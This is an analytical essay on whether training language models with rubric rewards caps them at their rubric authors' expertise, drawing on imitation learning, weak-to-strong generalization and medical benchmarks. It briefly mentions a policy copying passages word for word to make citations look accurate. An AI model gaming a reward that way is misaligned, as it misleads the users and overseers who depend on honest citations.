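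The results do not suggest that training on narrow criteria limited the model's abilities. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had already had supervised training, rose from 71.0 to 76.5 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. The same model fell to 68.6 when trained with rubrics on the original open questions. With the narrow criteria, its creative writing score rose from 51.6 to 58.9, and its score on a legal benchmark not used in training rose from 54.0 to 62.8. The legal gains were largest on open-ended writing tasks and smallest on case analysis that depends on detailed knowledge. The transfer results come from single runs, and language models judged both the legal benchmark and ArenaHard.

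These gains are compatible with a pull toward convention, because the policy started out weaker than its teachers. Such a pull helps where the policy's own answers are worse than the conventional one and hurts only where the policy could already do better. The experiment did not test for cases where it would hurt.

### Do more criteria make a better policy?

Gunjal and colleagues also tested which parts of a rubric matter. In each test, they trained the base policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 1,000 others. In the earlier comparison, rubrics written with a reference answer trained a better policy than rubrics written without one (35.9% against 32.0%). This seems to support the target reading, since the policy appears to benefit from imitating information in the reference answer.

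Two other results complicate it. First, the model writing the rubric also matters. Without a reference answer, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.1% to 32.7% for rubrics by the five other models tested. A better writer therefore made up part of the difference. Second, a baseline in which the judge compared each answer directly with the reference answer and rated it from 1 to 10 reached only 31.7%. This baseline rewards resemblance to a target most directly, yet breaking the reference answer into criteria worked better, so the benefit can't come only from pulling answers toward the reference. It might come from clearer judging, from criteria that allow more variation than the reference answer does, or from both.

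The next test changed the contents of the rubrics. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

| Rubric used in training | Score on the 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without the importance labels | 38.8% |

If rubric criteria act as necessary conditions, most of the improvement should come from the essential criteria, which any good answer must meet, and it does seem to. A policy trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%, so the essential criteria alone account for much of the improvement. The important and optional criteria, which a good answer might reasonably leave out, added another 2.3 points.

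The extra points on HealthBench don't show whether the longer rubrics taught better medicine or a fuller version of the conventional answer, because HealthBench itself grades with criteria from physicians. A model could gain points by giving better medical advice or by including more of the things doctors usually mention. An answer better than the physicians' own would gain nothing for being better, and it would lose points wherever it departed from their criteria.

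The difference may also be partly noise. Gunjal and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. An apparently identical arrangement, with o3-mini writing the rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in the first comparison and 37.2% in this one. That 1.3-point difference could reflect chance or an unreported change in the set-up, and it is more than half the gap between essential and complete rubrics. Removing the importance labels raised the score by 1.6 points, which would also be surprising if the labels were useful.

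Rubric training had a smaller advantage on a benchmark that isn't graded with rubrics. In the main experiments, it beat training with an unaided judge by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions have fixed answers, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. This gap is what one would expect if some of the HealthBench gain came from the match between training and test, but it does not measure how much, because the two experiments used different subjects and training data.

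Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help judge models agree with human preferences. They took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that practitioners had approved, and edited each answer to make a worse copy. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and rubrics written with reference answers helped more than those without. This is good evidence that rubrics help a judge notice when an answer has been made worse. But because the approved answer was always the correct choice, the test could not measure whether rubrics help a judge recognize a better one.

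### Criteria that reject good answers

The worked example matters only if real criteria sometimes fail good answers, and Aich and colleagues show that they do. To build a taxonomy of rubric defects, they had three experts write free-form criticisms of real rubrics. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from the first round of criticisms, and the experts revised them over four rounds until new rubrics showed no new kinds of defect. They used 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three by models.

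One of the resulting categories describes criteria that are too strict or that rest on wrong assumptions, "predictably penalizing prompt-faithful high-quality answers". It covers four situations:

- The rubric demands something that the prompt did not ask for. Their example is a haiku about winter that must contain at least five academic citations.
- A criterion assumes a context that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a particular legal jurisdiction, audience or tool.
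- A criterion takes off points for good practice, such as a reasonable caveat, an admission of uncertainty or a safety warning.
- A criterion is rigid, like the amlodipine item, for example because it insists on one software library for reading a data file.

Any of these could produce the pattern in the worked example, but some matter more than others to whether rubrics impose a ceiling. The haiku rubric is bad, and most authors would correct it if someone pointed out the problem. The last two are more serious because an expert may write them on purpose. A physician who always starts with amlodipine may not see the amlodipine criterion as narrow. A taxonomy lists the kinds of defect that occur but does not show how common they are in typical rubrics.

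Aich and colleagues then deliberately damaged 60 clean, expert-written rubrics to test whether a numerical check would detect the damage. In one version, a model rewrote half of the criteria to require a phrasing, format or method that the task did not. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 voted on whether each criterion was essential, giving a score from −1 (none said it was) to 1 (all did). The average score fell by 0.87 for rubrics that grade office-style documents and by 0.42 for rubrics that grade technical command-line tasks. So this vote can catch many narrow criteria, but it has the same weakness as the rubric, because simulated experts who share the author's convention will vote for it.

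HealthBench offers a different kind of evidence, about how reliably experts can apply existing criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. Nearly all combinations had only two graders, so most disagreements were one against one.

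Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4%, so doctors differed little in how strict they were overall. The remaining 81.8% depended on how a particular answer met a particular criterion, or on chance in a physician's judgement on the day.

Missing information explained a little of the disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same rate as where nothing was. This suggests that criteria don't break down mainly on controversial medical questions.

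The study has limited bearing on the target reading, because it measured whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they would have written the same criteria. It does show that a single met-or-not-met verdict can hide a real difference of opinion, and in rubric training the policy receives only the verdict. But disagreement alone doesn't push a policy toward convention. Errors would favour conventional answers only if physicians, or the judge that replaces them, were more likely to say "not met" when an answer was unusual. If errors fell equally on all kinds of answers, they would just add noise and slow learning. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was most common for answers of middling quality, but they did not test whether unusual answers fared worse.

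Teachers were arguing about the same problem long before language models. In "Writing to the Rubric" (1999), Linda Mabry warned that rubrics standardise students' writing as well as its marking, because students learn to write to the rubric. In "The Trouble with Rubrics" (2006), Alfie Kohn objected more broadly that the quality of a piece of writing is more than the sum of the parts on a list. In a 2009 paper on preset criteria, Royce Sadler observed that, in practice, a piece of work can strike an experienced teacher as excellent although it does not score especially well on the listed criteria. He added that a teacher may not realise that a quality matters until they see a piece that has it or lacks it.

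Kohn and Sadler argue from teaching experience rather than controlled experiments, so their work helps describe the mechanism but does not measure it. The comparison with students is also limited, because a student may care about the subject or accept a lower mark for a good idea, while a policy in rubric training is rewarded only for its score, often without a penalty to keep it close to its earlier behavior. If students write to the rubric, a policy would probably do so more thoroughly.

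Sadler's difficulty affects some rubrics more than others. Aich and colleagues report that education researchers distinguish analytic rubrics, which score one criterion at a time, from holistic ones, which lead to a single overall judgement. Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version is closer to a holistic rubric because its judge gives one overall rating, so it could in principle rate a brilliant answer highly even if the answer missed an item.

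### Looser wording, prohibitions and later revision

Defenders of rubric training can reply that these are faults of particular criteria, and that authors can write better ones. One remedy is more general wording, such as "looks for a reversible cause", which would accept the liquorice answer. But the judge would then need more knowledge, a requirement that the narrow criteria in *QUBRIC* were meant to avoid.

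Experiments with very general rubrics have had weak results. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. In one comparison they started from a version that averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks and trained it for 500 steps with each of several kinds of fixed rubric. A single general rubric for all prompts left the average at 54.8. Criteria written for each prompt raised it to 55.6, and to 56.7 when the model writing them could first read the results of a web search. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

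These results are evidence against using one list of criteria for every prompt, but they are weaker evidence about the remedy proposed here. A criterion like "looks for a reversible cause" is worded generally but is still specific to the prompt, because it would make no sense for a question about a broken leg. Neither experiment changed only how much freedom the wording allowed while keeping the subject of the criteria the same.

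Another remedy is to use negative criteria. A criterion that forbids a dangerous drug combination leaves every other plan open, so a rubric made mostly of prohibitions would let a very wide range of answers pass. In Gunjal and colleagues' test, though, the score was 37.2% with or without negative criteria. They suggest that good ones are hard to write in advance, since the writer has to guess which mistakes the model will make. Prohibitions alone also cannot teach a model much about what to include.

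Rubric writers don't have to guess in advance what to include if the criteria can change during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), each prompt starts with a rubric that people wrote. At every step, a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and looks for differences the rubric doesn't cover. It turns the useful ones into weighted criteria and adds them to the rubric before the policy is updated. In a typical step, it compares eight pairs of answers and produces about eight new criteria.

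Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives it no credit for that. But the remark is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a model that wrote a criterion to reward it would teach the policy a mistake. Rezaei and colleagues do not discuss this danger.

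Revising the rubrics during training worked better than keeping them fixed. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the fixed human rubrics raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 30.0% to 46.4%. Adding criteria during training raised it to between 54.0% and 55.0%. Much of this improvement seems to come from longer answers. On a version of the test that corrects for length, the fixed rubrics made almost no difference (28.2% before and 28.0% after), while the revised ones raised the win rate to between 30.4% and 31.5%. The model trained on revised rubrics also scored higher on held-out rubrics that contained only human criteria (62.7% to 63.2%, against 61.0%), so the added criteria did not make it worse at meeting the human ones.

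Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are in the rubric and some of which are missing. If $g_U$ is the update that the true quality would produce and $g_R$ is the update that the rubric produces, then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

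The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to a change in its parameters. The second is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric reduces that total, which lowers the limit on how far the rubric's update can be from the ideal one. The bound covers only omissions, because it assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there. If the amlodipine item is not part of what makes an answer good, adding other criteria does not remove the error it causes.

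A new criterion can still outweigh a bad one if it carries enough weight. In the worked example, the original rubric has 20 points and the better answers lose 4. Suppose that comparing answers leads to a new item, "identifies liquorice as a possible cause", that only the better answers meet. If the item is worth less than 4 points, the better answers still score below conventional ones, and strong optimisation still removes them. If it is worth exactly 4, the two kinds tie and keep their original odds. If it is worth 5, the better answers score 21 out of 25 and the conventional ones 20. With full marks multiplying probability by 1,000, better answers then make up about 30% of the total, compared with 8% under the original rubric. In the limit, the policy gives only better answers and so exceeds the authors' level.

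Shao and colleagues used a similar method at larger scale. At each step, a model read several of the policy's reports and the pages the policy had found, then wrote two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria captured strengths or new facts that the rubric had missed, and negative ones described bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The method then dropped criteria that every report met or every report failed, and kept those that best separated one report from another. Without these evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. Like HealthBench, the benchmarks score reports against rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they have the same weakness.

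The model that writes the new criteria need not be stronger than the policy. When Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT-4.1 models. In that run, Qwen3-8B received only the policy's final answers, not the pages behind them.

With revision, the limit is therefore what the rubric-writing model can recognise in an answer, rather than what the authors thought of in advance. Silver and Sutton's objection then applies again, with a model in place of the human rater. If the model can recognise that liquorice raises blood pressure, one good answer among sixteen can be enough to change the reward. Otherwise, it may well write a new criterion against that answer for leaving a patient with high blood pressure without a drug.

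## The comparison with learning by imitation

The view that rubrics limit a model to what their authors know treats a rubric as an indirect demonstration of what those authors would have said. Researchers studied learning from demonstrations long before language models existed, and they know a good deal about when a learner can surpass its teacher.

### Why a clone stops at the expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation. The learner trains on records of an expert's behaviour to predict which action the expert took in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model on expert-written answers is behaviour cloning.

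The training loss is lowest when the learner gives each action the same probability as the expert does. In the liquorice case, a perfect clone of the physician would recommend amlodipine and overlook the tea as often as the physician does. If the learner began to mention the tea, its loss would rise, because the demonstrations contain no such sentence. An imperfect clone may do better than the expert by luck, but training corrects every such departure as an error.

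On long tasks, a clone can also fall well below the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the shortfall. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\pi$ the clone, then

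$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The probability that the clone makes any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, the sum of its chances of a mistake at each step. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never demonstrated and could keep failing until the end, at a cost of up to $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound, $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the extra cost could reach 10, whereas it would be about 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

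Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this quadratic growth does occur in some problems. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged data. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the two disagree in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the growth is linear.

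*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the learner's shortfall must grow quadratically with the length of the task, even if the learner can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the shortfall grows only linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. This result assumes that the learner's model can represent the expert, uses the same parameters at every step and trains with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth remains unavoidable without further conditions. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall as a share of the total reward did not increase as the tasks got longer.

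Compounding errors are worse when actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when actions are discrete, as tokens are.

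None of this work raises the ceiling set by the expert's performance. Foster and colleagues measure how far a clone falls short of an expert they do not assume is optimal, so a clone with no shortfall is only as good as that expert. Rubric training avoids much of the problem of compounding errors because the judge scores the policy's own answers, including their mistakes. Whether it also avoids the ceiling depends on how learners in general outperform their demonstrators.

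### Ways past the demonstrator

One way is to remove the expert's random mistakes. Suppose the physician forgets the follow-up date in three replies out of ten. A clone that samples its answers in proportion to their probability forgets it just as often, but one that always gives its most probable answer includes the date every time, and so does better than the physician. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, reported this effect in chess. A language-model-style network trained on transcripts of games sometimes played better than every player in its training data, provided that it chose its moves with little randomness. The method works only if the expert's most common action is the right one, so it cannot supply the liquorice, which the physician always misses.

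A model that learns from several demonstrators can outperform each of them. If five doctors each choose the right treatment 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so a model that learned from all five and gave the majority's answer would be more accurate than any one of them. It could also combine one doctor's knowledge of kidneys with another's knowledge of drugs. But the majority is still wrong when most of the doctors make the same mistake, and doctors who went to similar medical schools share many mistakes.

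A rubric can reduce both forgetfulness and individual quirks before training starts. An author with time to write a list is less likely to forget the follow-up date than one answering a colleague between patients, and merging a panel's lists removes some of its members' quirks. These gains are enough to do better than a single author, but a merged list can contain at most what the authors know together.

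Ranking demonstrations allows a learner to go beyond the best of them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. The usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so a mediocre demonstrator produces a mediocre policy. Their method, T-REX, looks instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. A neural network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each state, and the probability that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$ is

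$$P(i\prec j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities agree with the ranking. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres. A reward that increases with distance fits the ranking, and it also gives a 60-metre walk a higher score than any of the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, they saved a reinforcement learning agent every 5 steps over 500 training steps and recorded how each saved version moved. They gave T-REX only the worst recordings, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for a simulated cheetah. The reward networks learned from 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts. Across the benchmarks, T-REX's policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

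Those rankings came from the true score, though Brown and colleagues report that the method also tolerates considerable noise in them. A harder requirement is that whatever separates bad demonstrations from mediocre ones also separates good performances from excellent ones. Distance travelled does this for a walking robot. In a ranking of medical answers, replies with more warnings might place higher, but beyond some point extra warnings would only confuse the reader.

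The strongest cases of learners surpassing their demonstrators come from training on outcomes instead of human judgement. In "Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" (2016), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong human players. After training on about 30 million positions from their games, it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with winning as its only reward, and went on to win more than 80% of its games against the original network.

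The complete program, AlphaGo, also searched ahead through possible moves, and this search worked better with the cloned network than with the reinforcement-learning network. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Rubric training can narrow a policy's answers in a similar way, as Kruszewski and colleagues found with formal proofs.

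"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random play and trained on 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training, so matching experts more closely did not make it the stronger player.

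AlphaGo Zero needed a training signal that didn't depend on any player's opinion and that a computer could produce millions of times. Go masters could have written criteria for each position, such as "strengthens the weak group in the corner", but no one trained AlphaGo that way. AlphaGo Zero's success supports the outcome-based rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend but offers little evidence about rubrics.

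### Strong students with weak teachers

Medicine and law rarely provide such a signal. A more relevant question there is what a model can learn from a supervisor that knows less than it does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor. For example, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks after learning from GPT-2's labels.

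Burns and colleagues compared the result with a ceiling, the accuracy of the same large model when it trains on correct labels. The measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

A value of 0 means the student performs as well as its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did not lower the student's final performance. A negative value means the student is worse than its supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the procedure with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student on three sets of yes-or-no judgements. The fifth column below shows the gap recovered after plain fine-tuning. The sixth shows the result of adding a loss from Burns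 and colleagues that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. The last shows the result of Lang and colleagues' method, which trains the student on its own answers wherever a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, plain fine-tuning | Ceiling | Gap recovered | With confidence loss | With selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
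| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The confidence loss helped on two tasks and made the student worse than its supervisor on the third. When Qwen-1.8B, a better supervisor, replaced GPT-2, the same loss recovered 33% of the gap on BoolQ. Rewarding a student for confidence in its own answers seems to help only where those answers already tend to be right.

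*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can fail when its supervisor labels unfamiliar material. The weak supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor. The paper's method trains the student with several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it received no information about their accuracy.

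Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report much higher numbers. They first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine research agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the true labels, so the search for a method used correct answers even though the student's training did not. Of two methods tested on other tasks, one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. One of the top methods gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, which was within the noise.

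Theory helps explain the mixed results. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that are linear functions of fixed features. Such a student copies only the supervisors' errors that it can represent. In one pair of examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 when its features cannot express the supervisors' largest mistakes and 6 when they can. Li and Cai also show that a student can beat its combined supervisors, beat the best single supervisor or match a student trained on correct labels, and that none of these results implies another.

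Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the elicitation argument for small two-layer networks. Their strong model starts with a rough estimate of the relevant feature's direction, and training on the weak model's labels makes that estimate exact. The proof guarantees that the strong model's error falls to a certain level, but no lower, and that level depends partly on the weak model's errors. Awano and Suzuki also cite a finding by Burns and colleagues that training must stop early, before the strong model starts to fit the weak model's mistakes.

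This last finding resembles the worked example in which better answers failed one criterion, and their share rose and then fell as training continued. In both cases, moderate training brings out what the model knows, and heavier training also teaches it the supervisor's errors.

However, a student in these experiments can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with some of the supervisor's labels, whereas a policy can exceed its rubric's authors while meeting every criterion, if the criteria allow better answers. The parallel is closest for criteria that are wrong. If Li and Cai's reasoning carries over, a consistent mistake such as always requiring amlodipine would do more harm than scattered ones, because a policy can easily learn a consistent rule and apply it to new patients.

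### What a rubric keeps of the demonstration

Cloning is optimal only when the model reproduces the expert's behaviour, whereas rubric training is optimal with any mixture of answers that pass the rubric. In the first worked example, training on the rubric raised the share of better answers from 10% to 23%. If the rubric authors had written only conventional demonstrations instead, perfect cloning would have reduced that share to zero. So the cloning ceiling does not apply directly to rubric training.

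When Bhattarai and colleagues compared the two methods on the same material, training with rubric rewards scored well above supervised training. But the scores were based on the rubrics, which favours the policy trained on them, and the comparison did not include human experts.

The ceiling returns as criteria become more numerous and specific. Suppose a certain share of better answers meets each criterion, independently of the others. The table gives the share that meets all of them.

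| Number of criteria | All better answers meet each one | 95% meet each one | 80% meet each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 1% |
| 40 | 100% | 13% | 0.01% |

As the second column shows, even a forty-item rubric excludes no good answers if every good answer meets all the items. But if each item reflects the author's own choices even slightly, a long rubric excludes most of the better answers. Rubrics in ComplexConstraints can reach forty items. The actual shares would fall more slowly than these, because real criteria are not independent. An answer built on a different treatment plan, for example, would probably fail several items together.

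Partial credit softens the effect, but less than one might expect. An answer that misses two of forty equally weighted items still scores 0.95. With Bhattarai and colleagues' drift penalty of 0.01, the tilting formula would cut its probability relative to an answer with full marks by a factor of about 150. Actual training stops well short of that but shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

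In the extreme case, a rubric lists every claim in the reference answer and penalises anything else, so only paraphrases of that answer pass. The model could still explain the plan in the reference answer more clearly than its author did, but it would lose points for recommending a better one. Rubric training would then amount to imitating the content of the reference answer, with freedom only in the wording.

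Rubrics also lack the kind of reward that let T-REX go beyond its demonstrations. An inferred reward that increases with distance keeps rising past the longest demonstrated walk. A rubric for the same robot might read "walks at least 30 metres without falling", and a walk of 60 metres would earn no more than one of 30. Revising the criteria during training restores part of the incentive to improve further, but each version of the rubric still has a maximum score.

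A rubric's maximum score has one advantage. A reward that keeps rising along an inferred trend will reward the wrong thing if the trend breaks down, as it might when a medical reply adds more and more warnings. Under a rubric, a policy that has met the warnings item gains nothing from that item by adding more.

### When the model with the rubric becomes the teacher

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with imitation. In its experiments, models scored far higher when they could read the rubric before answering. On medical prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria from the prompt alone and 78% with the rubric in view. Across four models, seeing the rubric added 43 to 46 percentage points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science.

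The method turns this gap into training. The student is the policy, which sees only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher is a frozen copy of the base policy, which sees the prompt and the rubric, with an instruction to satisfy the criteria without referring to them. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the student's answer and $T$ its length in tokens, the loss for that answer is

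$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,\,\text{rubric},\,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_0$ the frozen base policy and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$. The function $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities (a clipped form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Suppose the student has written "Start amlodipine 5 mg once a day" and is about to stop. The teacher, with the follow-up criterion in view, gives a high probability to continuing with a date for the next measurement, and the student learns to continue.

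Training uses no judge. GRPO, with the settings in the comparison, would need a judge to score 80 answers per prompt over the whole run, or about a million answers for the medical prompts. As in DAgger, the teacher also responds to situations the student reached by itself, so the student learns to continue from its own mistakes.

Rezaei and colleagues trained the four models on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. Self-distillation gained an average of 6.1 points over the base models in medicine and 4.9 in science, about the same as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which gained 5.9 and 4.5. Most results come from single runs, and the researchers treat differences below one point as ties.

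When the teacher saw a sample answer instead of the rubric, the two Qwen-2.5 models scored 2 to 3 points lower on the medical prompts. The same base model had written that answer while seeing the rubric, so this test does not compare rubrics with experts' answers. It does suggest that a model learns more from a list of criteria than from a single answer written to meet them.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO tied with self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9). A language model also audited the medical claims in the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers. After GRPO with the original judge, the number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that were false rose from 30.5% to 45.1%. After self-distillation, there were 25.8 claims per answer, 35.1% of them false.

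On the necessary-condition reading, the jump from 33% to 78% comes from elicitation. The model could already do much of what the criteria asked, and seeing the list prompted it to do so. But some of the jump must come from criteria that contain the answer, such as "recommends about 150 mEq", which the model can copy without any medical knowledge.

The two kinds of criteria should have different effects after training, when the student answers new prompts without a rubric. A habit such as naming warning signs carries over to the next patient, but the dose for one patient does not. This may partly explain why the student recovered only about 20% of the rubric's benefit in medicine and 11% in science. These percentages are rough because the measurements with and without training started from different baselines (33.0 and 25.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model).

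On the target reading, the student learns to write as though it could see the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the frozen teacher limits the possible improvement. This is exactly the cloning ceiling, but the demonstrator is the base policy given the rubric, and it may know far more medicine than whoever wrote the rubric. The student cannot learn a plan to which this teacher assigns a low probability, even if the plan would meet every criterion. GRPO could reward such a plan if the policy happened to sample it.

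Suppose the base policy mentions the liquorice in one answer out of ten. Given the physician's five criteria, it might still mention it and add the missing follow-up date. Or it might follow the list and leave the liquorice out. We can't tell these outcomes apart from the rubric scores, because the list gives no credit for the liquorice. The rubrics also came from RubricHub, where models write the criteria, so the student had no human author to surpass.

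## Models that outscore the experts who wrote the criteria

Language models now score higher than physicians on two medical benchmarks whose criteria physicians wrote. The benchmarks use rubrics to test models, not to train them, but they compare models directly with the kind of expert who writes rubrics.

### Physicians and models on the same questions

OpenAI built both benchmarks. On the first, HealthBench, physicians who wrote answers unaided scored lowest in tests with models from September 2024, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians who edited a model's answer could improve it, at least as the rubrics measured it. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians without any human editing.

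HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. The physicians who supplied the comparison answers had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
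| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Without ChatGPT for Clinicians, the lead over the physicians is small. GPT-5.4 alone scores 4.4 points higher than they do, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is level with them. ChatGPT for Clinicians scores 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone. It can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, so some of that gain may come from the tools around the model.

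The choice of cases probably worked against the models. In about a third of them, physicians were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI increased the share of the hardest conversations 3.5-fold. A set of cases chosen to expose physicians' weaknesses might have produced a wider gap.

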